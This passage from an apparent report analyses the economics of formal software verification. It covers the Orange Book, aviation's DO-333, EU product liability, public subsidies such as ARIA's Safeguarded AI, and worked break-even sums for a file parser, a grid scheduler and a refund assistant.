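Investors put money heavily into verification in 2026. The clearest example is &Truth, which announced $70 million of seed funding on 29 October. Its founders include Clark Barrett of Stanford University, who leads development of a widely used automatic solver, and Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore. The company plans to build on Lean, release its basic libraries as open source, and develop a "specification factory" to turn business requirements into formal specifications. According to TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs*, it had no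 public product, price or customer at the time.

&Truth says that AI makes proof work at least 100 times faster and that its own automation adds another factor of 100. Together these would cut the 20 person-years of the seL4 proof to less than four hours. The Signal estimate earlier in the report suggests a much smaller cost reduction, between 14 and 26 times, because people still had to write and review specifications. If &Truth can make proofs 10,000 times faster, specification will make up almost all of the remaining cost, and its specification factory will matter more than its provers.

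Harmonic's Aristotle fixed bugs in a C library for arithmetic with large numbers and proved that a faster version gave the same answers. Theorem worked with Anthropic on the 123 libraries and also proved that a sandbox, which confines an AI agent's actions, keeps it isolated. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes these and similar projects from late 2026. They are evidence of what the companies can prove, but they don't show that customers will pay for it.

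Fonseca also suspects that AI companies sell tokens below cost, which makes this a good time for large experiments. If token prices tripled, the estimated computing cost of the crash-freedom project would rise from $2.5 million to $7.5 million, or from about $10,500 to $31,400 for each of its 239 proofs. A start-up that based its own prices on today's token prices could then lose money on every new customer.

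Even companies with expert staff sometimes choose less than a full proof. For Cedar, a language for writing access rules, AWS verified a model in Dafny and later in Lean but wrote the production program in Rust. The developers tested whether the program matched the model instead of proving that it did. They explained in 2024 that few programmers knew Lean, that it lacked useful libraries, and that errors in code generated from it would be hard to trace. An AI agent can now help with each of these problems, but a buyer may still prefer a program that its own staff can repair.

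Most of the large AI verification projects of 2026 don't show whether verified tools can compete for customers. Anthropic and Theorem worked on open-source libraries, and DeepMind on code from a free messaging app, so neither project had to win a sale from an unverified rival. AWS's Automated Reasoning checks are a better test because they are already on sale alongside unverified tools for the same narrow task. A company that wants to check its chatbot's answers can buy them at a published price or use an ordinary language model as a judge.

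Neither AWS's price list nor An and colleagues' benchmark shows which option customers prefer. The earlier calculation for the lender suggests that each kind of tool could find customers, depending on how much harm a wrong answer does.

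## Choose a public remedy: mandates, liability or subsidies

A proof can benefit society by more than it costs and still be a bad purchase for the customer. In the file-reader example, a customer who bears only a tenth of the harm gains $4,000 a year from the proof, including the saving on insurance. The proof costs $4,440, so the customer turns it down. A government can close this gap of $440 per customer by changing any of four terms in the break-even condition.

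| Remedy | Term it changes | Change that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate: customers may use only verified readers | N, the customers who share the cost | 59 customers instead of 50 |
| Liability: whoever pays for the proof also pays for more of the harm | s, their share of the loss | 11.5% instead of 10% |
| Certification credit: a proof replaces tests that a regulator requires | K, the saving on certification | $1,440 instead of $1,000 |
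| Subsidy: public money pays for part of the proof | C, the yearly cost of specification and proof | $22,000 of the seller's $95,000 |

The example is a close case, so small changes to it can change the result. Unlike the other remedies, a mandate also binds customers who have no use for the proof. If only trusted staff open files with the reader, an attack is very unlikely, and the law makes their employer pay $4,440 for almost no benefit.

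### The Orange Book and its top class

By about 1970, the US military wanted computers that people with different security clearances could share. Its advisers reported that existing technology couldn't protect classified data on such a machine from users without clearance. In 1983 the Department of Defense published criteria, known as the Orange Book, for evaluating the security of commercial systems. This history comes largely from *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) by Lipner, who reviewed the criteria and managed a security project at the computer maker DEC.

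The Orange Book sorted systems into classes. C2 required controls on what each user could open and a record of what users did. B1 added labels such as "secret", which users could not override. A1, the top class, required a formal proof that the system's design was consistent with a mathematical model of security. Officials expected vendors to have their existing products evaluated at C2 and then move up as the market grew.

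An A1 proof covered a system's design but not its code. Officials had planned a class A2 that covered the code too, but proofs about code were too slow. In one early project, trained specialists each verified two to six lines a day, and there were fewer than 200 such specialists. DEC's security kernel for its VAX computers had almost 50,000 statements. At that rate, with 220 working days a year, proving it would have taken 38 to 114 person-years.

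Robert Boyer and J Moore, who built one of the leading automatic provers, called this compromise a travesty of mathematical proof because nobody had shown that the running program followed the design. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI defended it, arguing that proofs about code were irrelevant if the specification was wrong, and that vendors would be three or four versions ahead by the time anyone had proved the whole system correct. AI has weakened Neumann's second argument, since a proof can now keep up with frequent releases.

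Few customers bought A1 systems. Honeywell's SCOMP, a secure minicomputer, became the first A1 system in 1985, and the company sold fewer than 30 of the original version. Even a proof costing $190,000, today's estimated price for the Signal proof, would have added over $6,300 to the cost of each machine. When Honeywell planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% over B3, the class below. Honeywell aimed for B3 and did no more formal work.

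DEC went further, building a VAX security kernel that its developers were confident could earn an A1 rating. DEC began planning it in 1981 and had a prototype by 1984, but customers didn't fully test it until late 1989. By then the computer it ran on was slow and expensive beside newer models, and many customers had moved from large shared computers to workstations. To save time, the developers had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way to connect computers in an office. Export controls would have hindered sales even to close NATO allies. Lipner cancelled the kernel in 1990 because the market was too small to repay the cost.

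In the break-even condition, the A1 rule left N small and made D and Q large. Official evaluation added to the delay. The Blacker devices, which protected a military data network, received their A1 rating in 1991, seven years after development began and after five years of evaluation. The agencies that were supposed to create the market often issued tenders that implied strict security, then waived or weakened the requirement and bought a cheaper, more modern product. Each waiver shrank the market, which raised the price of the next secure system and made another waiver more likely.

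### Why "C2 by '92" did better

In 1987 the government adopted a new policy, with the slogan "C2 by '92", that required agencies handling national security information to use systems of class C2, which needed no proof. Lipner's figures show 24 completed evaluations from 1984 to 1991 and 52 from 1992 to 1998, though some products were evaluated several times. Only four of the 76 evaluations were at A1.

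This mandate worked because vendors could meet it with products they already sold. Most put their standard operating systems through a C2 evaluation, and government buyers then had trouble finding one that had not been evaluated. The features C2 required are common today, but Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway. Outside government, demand for anything stronger stayed weak. In 1991, the National Academies described a two-tier market in which agencies with classified data and their suppliers were likely to ask for Orange Book ratings and most other buyers were not.

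Even C2 produced a lot of paperwork. The Orange Book asked for little design documentation at that level, but by the mid-1980s evaluators demanded much more because they couldn't otherwise understand the systems. Vendors hired people to write documents for the evaluators that the vendors' own programmers never used. Interpretations of the requirements also shifted. An early draft had named IBM's access-control product RACF as an example of C2, but in 1984 evaluators rated it C1. Vendors and evaluators also argued over whether a channel between two running programs counted as a "named object", which would need its own access controls.

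A proof checker would settle some of these disputes today, because a machine can recheck the proof and nobody has to trust the vendor's documents. People would still have to argue about what counts as a named object, which is a question about the specification.

The Common Criteria, an international scheme, replaced the Orange Book in 1999 and kept many of its practices. By then, independent researchers were finding security holes in commercial products for a living, and evaluated products did no better under attack than others. In 2014 the US arm of the scheme concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems gave too little security to justify their cost. It now checks a narrow list of features with specified tests. Lipner thinks the Orange Book did more harm than good.

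### Britain's requirement for proof

The British Ministry of Defence proposed a stricter rule in May 1989, when it published a draft of Defence Standard 00-55 that required suppliers to use formal methods to specify and verify safety-critical software. A month earlier, a minister had told Parliament that consultation would decide how far formal methods would be mandatory (Hansard, 1989). *The Development and Deployment of Formal Methods in the UK* (Jones and Thomas, 2022) reports that several defence companies tried to have the draft withdrawn. The Ministry issued it anyway as an interim standard in April 1991 and made it binding on SHOLIS, a system that helps helicopters land on ships.

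The full version followed in August 1997 and kept the requirement. The third issue dropped it and recommended civil standards instead, including those for aircraft software and the general safety standard IEC 61508. The Ministry was a large customer, but its suppliers also sold to civil buyers, who weren't asking for proofs. A rule that applied only to British defence contracts made those companies maintain a separate way of working for one client.

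According to Jones and Thomas, the same major European companies have repeatedly blocked attempts to make formal methods mandatory in the civil standard IEC 61508, which only recommends them. For the most critical software that runs continuously, the standard allows at most one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Testing alone can't show that software meets this limit, because 95% confidence would take about 300 million hours, or 34,000 years, without a failure.

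Those companies had reason to fear the cost. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, the regulator decided that the main protection system's software needed formal verification, but the American company Westinghouse had already developed about 100,000 lines of code without a formal specification. Engineers in Britain had to translate the design documents into mathematics by hand before they could analyse the software. The work ran from 1989 to 1993, took more than 80 people at its peak and cost £7 million, or about £70 a line. In a review, the operator, Nuclear Electric, attributed much of the expense to the manual translation and recommended planning for verification during design.

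AI would make the translation much cheaper today. People would still have to check that it matches the meaning of the design documents, and if the mandate came late, they would still have to guess what engineers at another company had intended.

### Credit for proof in aviation

Aircraft regulators instead let proof replace work they already required. Airliner software has to meet a standard called DO-178, and Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, report that companies can spend up to seven times as much on verification, mostly testing, as on the rest of development, so K could be very large. A supplement called DO-333, issued in December 2011, lets a company use formal verification in place of some of those tests, and EASA, the European regulator, recognises it in *AMC 20-115D*.

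The supplement had to solve a problem that the function `find` illustrates. Under DO-178, testers measure which lines of the program their tests have run. If no test reaches a line, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line shouldn't be there. A proof runs no lines, so this measure is useless. DO-333 replaces it with four checks:

- Engineers have proved every requirement and justified every assumption behind the proofs.
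- The requirements state an output for every possible input. A specification of `find` that covered only lists containing `v` would fail here.
- The outputs depend only on the inputs that the design names.
- The program contains no code that serves no requirement. People have to review this by hand, because a proof can't reliably find all such code.

Airbus used this approach before the supplement existed. Its engineers write the requirement for each small function as a formal contract, write the function in C, and give both to a proving tool. They also analyse the compiled code to check that the compiler preserved what they proved. Airbus replaced some testing of individual functions this way on the A380, A350 and A400M aircraft. Moy and Ledinot report that this took less effort overall than testing, mainly because the tool can repeat the proof after each change. Engineers still test the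 assembled system, including its timing and behaviour on real hardware.

The aircraft maker Dassault tried proof on flight-control software, in units of about 50,000 lines. An automatic method proved about 85% of the conditions the software needs to work properly, and other provers handled the rest. Dassault can't say how much it saved, because the proofs supplemented a manual analysis that it had never done by testing. Moy works for AdaCore, which sells verification tools, and the co-authors include staff of both aircraft makers, so these results come from people with a stake in the method.

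Formal recognition mattered because without it each company had to persuade the authorities by itself. Airbus did get credit for proofs on the A380 under the older standard, but *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) notes that convincing the certifiers was apparently "not a trivial matter". Even with the supplement, NASA found that suppliers and certifiers needed more guidance, and in 2012 it commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to produce worked examples, which NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* presents.

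Credit for proof can put off the companies it is meant to help if they fear that regulators will then always require proof. Britain's air traffic service, NATS, considered giving its regulator formal proofs for a new control system called iFACTS. At one meeting, which Thomas attended, somebody objected that the regulator might then demand equally strong evidence every time. NATS went ahead, and its contractor delivered the system with proofs. A regulator could remove this fear by promising that a voluntary proof for one product will not raise the requirements for the next.

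The approach also works only where regulators already require costly tests that a proof could replace. No regulator requires thousands of tests for a nurse scheduler.

### Whether proof helps a seller in court

Liability changes who pays when a tool fails. The European Union's new law on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), classes software as a product. It applies to products that first reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. An official correction in May 2026 moved that date one day earlier.

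An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. These rules weaken the usual defence of an unverified tool, that its maker followed good practice. A proof also doesn't excuse a seller whose product is defective anyway.

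Suppose a house burns down and the owner blames an AI heating controller. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the seller to disclose relevant evidence. If the seller refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if the owner shows that this is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

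The seller can rebut these presumptions, and a proof can help. For example, a proof that the controller never sets the boiler above 80 degrees would rebut a claim that the software ordered a higher temperature, as long as the house ran the verified version and the compiled program matches the verified code. It wouldn't rebut a claim that 80 degrees was too hot, that a sensor gave false readings, or that the instructions were unclear. The court can also require the seller to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, so a million lines of Lean would need a plain explanation.

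Disclosure can hurt the seller too. A proof comes with a list of assumptions, for example that the sensor is accurate to within two degrees. If the seller's own records show that sensors drift by ten degrees, the owner's lawyer can use the list to find the discrepancy.

Other parts of the directive put more pressure on unverified software:

- A maker escapes liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge was such that nobody could have discovered the defect. An expert for the injured person could now run an AI prover on the old code and show that a method available at the time finds the bug.
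- The maker's liability doesn't fall because a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage.
- A maker who controls a product's updates stays responsible for faults in later versions, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. A proof of the first version is therefore not enough.
- A contract can't remove or limit liability towards the injured person.

The directive doesn't make verification a legal standard, however. A product isn't defective just because a better one exists, so a victim can't win by pointing to a verified rival. Only individuals can claim, so a company whose factory stops can't. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of personal files. It doesn't cover the copying of data, so the file reader's biggest risk, a theft of customer records, is mostly outside this law, though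 data protection law may apply.

The biggest gain for verification is likely to be in physical products such as heating controllers, cars and medical pumps. Even there, an uninsured seller can't pay more than it has. If a start-up with $3 million causes $300 million of damage, it can pay at most 1% of the harm, so s can't exceed 1%. Small software companies can also pass the risk on if the maker of a larger product agrees by contract not to recover its losses from them when their component is defective. That maker then has a good reason to ask for a proof before it installs the component.

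No court has yet applied the directive, so it is unclear how much weight judges will give a formal proof. There is some older evidence from contracts. The British company Praxis, which specified its software formally, gave some clients free warranties and agreed to repair major faults in one air traffic system at no charge for five years. Praxis could afford this because the formal specification distinguished errors, which Praxis had to fix, from changes of mind, which the client had to pay for. The warranty ended if the client changed the software or hired another company to do so.

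### What the Cyber Resilience Act adds

Most of the duties that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts on makers of hardware and software apply from 11 December 2027. But since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report severe incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). They must send a first warning within 24 hours, and the duty also covers products that were already on sale, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026).

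Every exploited bug now takes up the maker's staff time and causes some embarrassment, which raises s a little. The reports could matter more as data, because sellers currently have to guess p0, the yearly chance of failure without a proof. If authorities published failure counts by type of product, buyers and insurers could estimate p0, and a seller could show how many of the reported failures its theorem would have prevented.

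The Act may also give sellers some credit for certification. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act implementation* timeline lists a measure, planned for the end of 2026, that would let certain Common Criteria certificates count as evidence that a product complies. The strictest level of the Common Criteria requires formal verification of the design, but most products aim for lower levels that don't. Unless sellers gain something from proof that they can't get from a cheaper certificate, they will choose the cheaper one, as Honeywell did when it settled for B3.

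### What subsidies have bought

Public money paid for much of the successful verified software, including the cryptography in web browsers. Subsidies work best on C, because a proof of a shared component benefits everyone who uses it, and no single user has a reason to pay for all of it. They do less to increase demand for verified software.

Britain's Alvey Programme spent £350 million at 1982 prices on computing research from 1983 to 1987, and formal methods were one of its several themes. Its director said it had brought formal methods from universities into industry. The record since then is mixed. IBM and Oxford University used Z, a formal notation, to specify parts of CICS, a profitable IBM product that banks use to process transactions. They found more errors early, and the project won a national award in 1992. When some of the participants met in 2011, they found little trace of Z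 at the IBM laboratory. Its supporters had moved to other jobs, and less sympathetic managers had replaced them.

A demonstration for the US National Security Agency (NSA) had a similar outcome. The agency paid Praxis to build Tokeneer, a system that controls entry to a secure area, to test whether formal methods were practical. The NSA found no faults and said that the team was the most productive it had seen. But the project led to no further NSA contracts and no sales of the verification tools.

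The largest current British effort is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that runs until the end of 2027. It originally planned to train AI for specific safety-critical tasks, prove limits on what that AI could do, and use the results to persuade governments that powerful AI should operate only behind verified gatekeepers, which would block any action without adequate guarantees. The plan has since changed a great deal, and in late 2025 ARIA stopped a competition to choose a team to develop the AI itself. The programme's founder said ARIA would probably have chosen no winner, because ordinary AI progress was going to supply most of what the team would have built (ARIA, 2025).

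Under the programme's new thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the £18 million saved goes to tools that let many AI agents write and check proofs together. Ammann also concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA cancelled the second phase of applied projects in areas such as energy and supply chains, but first-phase projects will run to their end. In May 2026 it opened a competition in which some teams build and verify security-critical software and others attack it.

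Applied projects have so far reported more preparation than results. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes one, SAILS, which aims to make medicine supplies more reliable. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and chose the most promising uses, which it is now testing with companies. ARIA gives no figures for money saved, shortages avoided or systems sold, so buyers can't yet tell from the project whether a verified planner beats an ordinary one. The programme's target is benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year in areas such as balancing the electricity grid.

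In the thesis, Ammann also recognises the problem that defeated Tokeneer, which is that a proof has institutional value only if someone else, such as a regulator or another company, is willing to act on it. ARIA therefore funds research on how people who didn't produce a proof can be sure that it describes the system in front of them, without necessarily seeing that system's confidential details.

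American programmes aim at different costs. DARPA's PROVERS pays for tools that let ordinary engineers keep proofs up to date as their code changes, which lowers U and the need for scarce experts. In 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed The Great Refactor, which would spend about $100 million on having AI translate 100 million lines of old C and C++ code into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects most memory errors. That is about $1 a line, compared with an estimated $670 for seL4, but the guarantee is much weaker. A translated program can still stop on a failed assertion or give wrong answers, and the translation may introduce new mistakes. It may still be the better purchase for widely used code that nobody will ever specify in full.

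Subsidies also have weaknesses. Grants go to projects that officials find interesting, and the money ends whether or not customers have appeared. The seL4 team lost its main public backer in 2021, and its users then had to organise support themselves. A government can reduce this risk by paying for results instead of research, for example by promising to buy the first hundred copies of a verified grid controller that meets a published specification. Such a promise raises N, which was too low in the A1 market, but only if agencies can't waive it.

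### Proposals to require verified AI

Some researchers want governments to require verification, not just encourage it. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro would require proof that a DNA synthesiser's output is safe, and have also proposed computer hardware that runs a program only if it comes with a proof that it obeys the rules. ARIA's original plan for gatekeepers took a similar approach. Supporters argue that the other remedies all leave the decision to whoever buys or builds the tool, which fails when the buyer intends harm. A customer who wants to make a pathogen will avoid a DNA synthesiser with verified screening, however large the subsidy, and liability is no remedy because the customer can't pay for the deaths afterwards.

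The main objection to mandates is that a law freezes a specification that may turn out to be wrong. The Orange Book's model of security had two rules. People could read a file only if their clearance was at least as high as its label, and a program could write only to files with labels at least as high as its own level. In 1985 John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory described System Z, which responds to any request by lowering every clearance and every label to the lowest level. All the levels are then equal, so both rules hold even though everyone can read everything. McLean claimed that the model's main security theorem could be proved for this system. Others disputed whether that refuted the model, and a rule against changing labels would exclude System Z.

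The model also suited few customers. Banks cared more about unauthorised changes to data than about secrecy, and a military trial found that email on a system built around the model was almost unusable. By then, research and product development had followed the official definition for years. A law that fixed today's list of dangerous DNA sequences would become outdated in the same way, and a manufacturer could still have a perfect proof of compliance after the threat had moved to sequences not on the list.

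Mandates also tend to favour incumbents. If an evaluation costs $1 million, a company that sells 100,000 copies must add $10 to the price to recover the cost, while a new rival with 100 customers must add $10,000. Separate national rules add to the expense. The Orange Book scheme accepted only American vendors, other countries set up their own schemes, and some companies had to go through evaluation twice. AI lowers the cost of the proofs but not the cost of having officials examine the specification, so evaluation fees may become the larger barrier.

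Finally, sellers respond to a rule by producing whatever evidence the rule accepts. Under the Orange Book, they produced documents. Under a law that required only "formal verification", they would probably supply trivial theorems, which AI can now write in any quantity. A rule would need to name the property to be proved, and a public body would have to rerun the proof on the version sold.

Lawmakers can limit these problems by how they write the requirement. They could require every DNA synthesiser to refuse any order that matches an official list, and let experts update the list without a new law. One proof could then cover every version of the list, as with the nurse scheduler's rules. The law could accept other equally strong evidence, so that a small company isn't tied to one method. It would have to apply to all suppliers, because a hostile customer could otherwise order from a single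 exempt supplier or from a country without the rule.

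## Do the sum for three products

A proof pays for itself when s(p0 − p1)L + K is greater than C/N + D + Q + U, with every amount counted for one customer over one year. The tool's ordinary price is left out because the buyer pays it with or without the proof. The three products are a file-parsing library, a scheduling assistant for a power grid, and a customer-service assistant that applies a company's refund rules. Published figures exist for the losses in the first case and the error rates in the third. Nearly all the values for the grid scheduler are assumptions, so its result mainly shows which assumptions matter.

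### What one faulty file parser cost

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC*, attribute the crash to an out-of-bounds read in the parser for the product's configuration files. The version of `find` with `<=` has the same kind of error.

Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates the direct loss to the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. The outage hit 125 of them and cost an average of $44 million each, from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. Parametrix, which sells insurance against such outages, expected policies to cover at most 10% to 20% of the total. Gorelick (2024) reports that two other firms that analyse insurance risk also expected most of the damage to be uninsured.

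Customers had little hope of recovering the rest from CrowdStrike. Delta Air Lines put its loss at $500 million, and CrowdStrike's lawyer replied that it owed less than $10 million, or 2% of that, according to Fortune's *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). In May 2025 a judge let part of Delta's lawsuit continue. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reports that the contract between the two companies will probably limit any damages to single-digit millions. CrowdStrike also offered customers compensation packages, and the terms call the customer a "releasor", meaning someone who gives up a legal claim.

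CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies* lists $60.1 million of expenses from the incident in one financial year and $117.7 million in the next. CrowdStrike (2026) reports another $3.6 million for the following six months. The total, $181.4 million, is about 3.4% of the Fortune 500's loss. This is only a rough measure of the seller's share, because it includes CrowdStrike's own legal and testing costs but leaves out the compensation packages. Counting smaller customers' losses would lower the percentage.

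The failure did not drive many customers away either. By July 2026 CrowdStrike's annual recurring revenue had grown 25% in a year, to $5.84 billion, and the company was keeping a larger share of its customers. Delta was still using the product while suing the company.

### A file parser with a proof of crash freedom

Suppose a company sells a product to 1,000 large businesses, and the product contains an AI-written parsing library. The customers can't judge a proof, so the seller can't charge extra for one. The seller gains from a proof only by avoiding its own share of the losses.

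| Term | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| s, seller's share of the loss | 3.4% | CrowdStrike's expenses and Parametrix's total |
| p0, yearly chance of failure without the proof | 0.1% | Assumption |
| p1, yearly chance with the proof | 0.05% | Assumption |
| L, loss per customer | $44 million | Parametrix |
| K, saving on certification or insurance | $0 | Assumption |
| C, yearly cost of specification and proof | $75,000 | Earlier proof estimate, plus assumptions below |
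| N, customers | 1,000 | Assumption |
| D, delay | $100 | Assumption |
| Q, lost performance | $0 | The proof adds nothing to the running program |
| U, upkeep | $52 | 26 updates a year at $2,000 (assumption), shared by 1,000 customers |

```
gain = 0.034 × (0.001 − 0.0005) × $44,000,000 = $748
cost = $75,000/1,000 + $100 + $0 + $52        = $227
```

The verified library comes out ahead by $521 per customer. The value of p0 is based on the assumptions that an outage of this size hits a quarter of large companies once in ten years, which gives each company a 2.5% chance per year, and that this risk is split equally among 25 components.

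The calculation for C assumes ten entry points at the earlier estimate of $12,000 each, $30,000 for an outside review of the specification, and a useful life of two years. The $12,000 estimate used Keles's figure of a billion lines of proof, but OpenNET gives about 180 million. With OpenNET's figure, the computing cost per entry point would fall from about $10,500 to $1,900. Labour would still cost about $1,200, for a total of about $3,100. The $12,000 is the safer figure, because most customers would need the library proved for x86 processors. Leip believes the x86 proof published in October 2026 was the first to cover the whole run of a standard Linux program.

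The proof only halves the risk in this sum because it shows that one test program never crashes, which doesn't cover every way of using a library. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a library that opens, reads and closes files. Its fuzz test opens the file, reads up to 64 bytes once and closes it. An AI agent can prove that this never crashes. But the read function limits each request to the size of the whole file instead of the part still unread, so a customer who asks for 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte file reads 16 bytes past the end.

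Lim and colleagues propose test programs that can make any legal sequence of calls, so that one proof covers every program that makes only legal calls to the library. They have released such test programs for 29 libraries as challenges for AI provers. Theorems about these programs are harder to prove because the file's state carries over from call to call and the sequences can be arbitrarily long.

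Fuzz tests alone cost the unverified rival very little. *OSS-Fuzz-Gen*, which uses a language model to write them, cost about $10 per library in model fees ($203 for 20 libraries), according to *FuzzAgent* (2026). Its tests reached only half as many branches of the code as the libraries' existing fuzz tests.

### A grid scheduler with an output check

Each day, an AI model proposes a plan for which power stations should run, and a verified program releases the plan only if it obeys the grid's limits. The buyer is a grid operator.

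| Term | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| s, operator's share of the loss | 50% | Assumption; the rest falls on people and firms that lose power |
| p0, yearly chance of a harmful plan without the check | 2% | Assumption, after ordinary simulation and staff review |
| p1, yearly chance with the check | 0.5% | Assumption; the grid model or sensors may be wrong |
| L, loss from a harmful plan | $10 million | Assumption |
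| K, saving on certification or insurance | $0 | Assumption |
| C, yearly cost of specification and proof | $118,000 | $190,000 for the proof, as estimated for Signal, and $400,000 for the grid's rules (assumption), over five years |
| N, operators | 20 | Assumption |
| D, delay | $5,000 | Assumption |
| Q, lost performance | $10,000 | Assumption: ten sound plans held back, at $1,000 each |
| U, upkeep | $10,000 | Assumption |

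```
gain = 0.5 × (0.02 − 0.005) × $10,000,000            = $75,000
cost = $118,000/20 + $5,000 + $10,000 + $10,000      = $30,900
```

The verified scheduler comes out ahead, but two of the guesses could easily be wrong by enough to reverse this. If ordinary simulation already keeps p0 down to 1%, the gain falls to $25,000 and the unverified scheduler is the better buy. The unverified scheduler is also the better buy if the check holds back more than 54 sound plans a year, about 15% of them.

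A third option is to write the same checker and test it without proving it correct. The operators would still need the $400,000 of work on the rules that define a safe plan, which is most of the cost. The proof adds only $1,900 a year per operator, so it pays for itself if it prevents one more harmful plan in every 2,600 years of operation.

### A refund assistant with a solver

The third buyer is a company whose chatbot answers 120,000 refund questions a year. The verified tool uses a solver-based check like the one AWS sells. The unverified rival uses a language model to check each answer against the refund rules. The error rates come from An and colleagues' benchmark. Both tools send unapproved answers to employees.

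| Term | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| s, company's share of the loss | 100% | Assumption: the company pays for its own mistakes |
| p0, chance per question that a wrong answer gets past the language model | 0.88% | Benchmark; assumes the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time |
| p1, chance per question that one gets past the solver | 0.18% | Same |
| L, loss if every answer were wrong | $12 million | Assumption: $100 for each of 120,000 answers |
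| K, saving on certification or insurance | $0 | Assumption |
| C, yearly cost of the formal rules | $2,000 | Assumption |
| N, companies sharing the rules | 1 | Each company has its own rules |
| D, delay | $0 | Assumption |
| Q, extra work for employees, and the check's fee | $132,500 | Benchmark; assumes $3 per question passed to an employee |
| U, changes to the rules | $1,000 | Assumption |

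```
gain = 1 × (0.0088 − 0.0018) × $12,000,000     = $84,000
cost = $2,000 + $0 + $132,500 + $1,000         = $135,500
```

The unverified tool wins by $51,500, because the solver-based check withholds too many correct answers, as it did for the lender.

The formal rules are cheap to write. In *Agentic Separation Logic Specification Synthesis* (2026), AI systems wrote specifications for a large C++ codebase for between $3.50 and $24.80. Most of the $2,000 in the table pays people to check the drafts.

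More careful review could reverse the result. With the approval rates from the airline test, the gain would be $105,600 and the cost about $37,000. That test was too small to rely on, but a company could test the check on its own rules with at least 33 wrong answers. If the check approved none of them, the company could be 95% confident that the check approves wrong answers less often than the language model does.

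### Which changes reverse the results

The table changes one term at a time. Each cell gives the winner, then the gain and the cost per customer.

| Change | File parser | Grid scheduler | Refund assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | Verified: $748, $227 | Verified: $75,000, $30,900 | Unverified: $84,000, $135,500 |
| People write and maintain the proof | **Unverified**: $748, $3,700 | Verified: $75,000, $54,900 | No change: a solver does the proving |
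| The payer bears the whole loss | Verified: $22,000, $227 | Verified: $150,000, $30,900 | No change: it already does |
| The payer bears none of the loss | **Unverified**: $0, $227 | **Unverified**: $0, $30,900 | Unverified: $0, $135,500 |
| 10 customers | **Unverified**: $748, $12,800 | Verified: $75,000, $36,800 | Unverified: $84,000, $133,700 |
| 10,000 customers | Verified: $748, $113 | Verified: $75,000, $25,000 | Unverified: $84,000, $133,500 |

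The bold entries are reversals. The costs of human proof are based on seL4's $670 a line, for a parser of 10,000 lines and a grid checker of 2,000, plus a full-time proof engineer for upkeep. Proving crash freedom should cost less per line than proving functional correctness, as seL4 did, but the parser's proof would still be too expensive at a fifth of seL4's cost per line.

The parser is the product that AI has made viable. It needs at least 196 customers, or a seller that bears just over 1% of the loss. It also needs a proof of ordinary difficulty. *please measure verification burden* guesses, from its author's experience as a proof engineer, that the effort varies by a factor of three to ten between problems. The proof would still pay at three times the cost, but not at ten times, which would raise the cost to $767.

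Theorem's *lf-lean* suggests that the saving in labour can be even larger than in these sums. AI models translated 1,276 statements from a textbook into Lean and proved the translations correct, with about two person-days of help. Theorem estimates that people would have needed two and a half years for the proofs alone. But the statements come from teaching material, and the two days exclude the work of building the tool.

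The parser's result also depends on having large customers. Dantas and colleagues cite a typical cost of just over £6,000, or about $8,000, for a cyberattack on a small British business. If an attack costs that much, the proof prevents $4 of expected harm per customer a year. Even a fully liable seller with 10,000 small customers would lose money, since proof and upkeep alone cost it $12.70 per customer.

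The grid scheduler stays competitive under every change except the loss of liability, because its buyers have a lot at stake and the proof is a small part of the cost. None of the listed changes helps the refund assistant. Its main expense comes from correct answers that the check withholds, and that expense stays the same however many companies share the rules.

### Confine the expensive check to the riskiest cases

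In *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, Ozzie Gooen argued in June 2026 that people overestimate the safety tax because they assume it falls on every action. If a company spends 100 times as much on 0.1% of an AI system's actions, the total cost is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 = 1.099 times the original. The company could plausibly bear this increase of about 10% even against competitors that pay no safety tax.

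The refund assistant shows that this can work. Suppose 5% of the questions concern large refunds, where a wrong answer costs $1,500 on average, and the company uses the solver only for those 6,000 questions. The solver stops 42 more wrong answers a year, which saves $63,000. The cost of extra work for employees falls to about $6,600, and the rules add $3,000, for a total of $9,600. The verified tool now saves the company over $53,000 more than it costs. This works because the company knows the size of the refund before it answers.

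Gooen assumes that someone can identify the dangerous actions in advance, which is much harder for many systems. If a system takes a million actions and 1,000 are dangerous, a filter that catches 900 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones will flag 10,890 actions in all. Giving each of them the expensive treatment more than doubles the total cost. To keep the increase near 10%, the filter could flag only about one safe action in 10,000, and it would still miss 100 dangerous ones.

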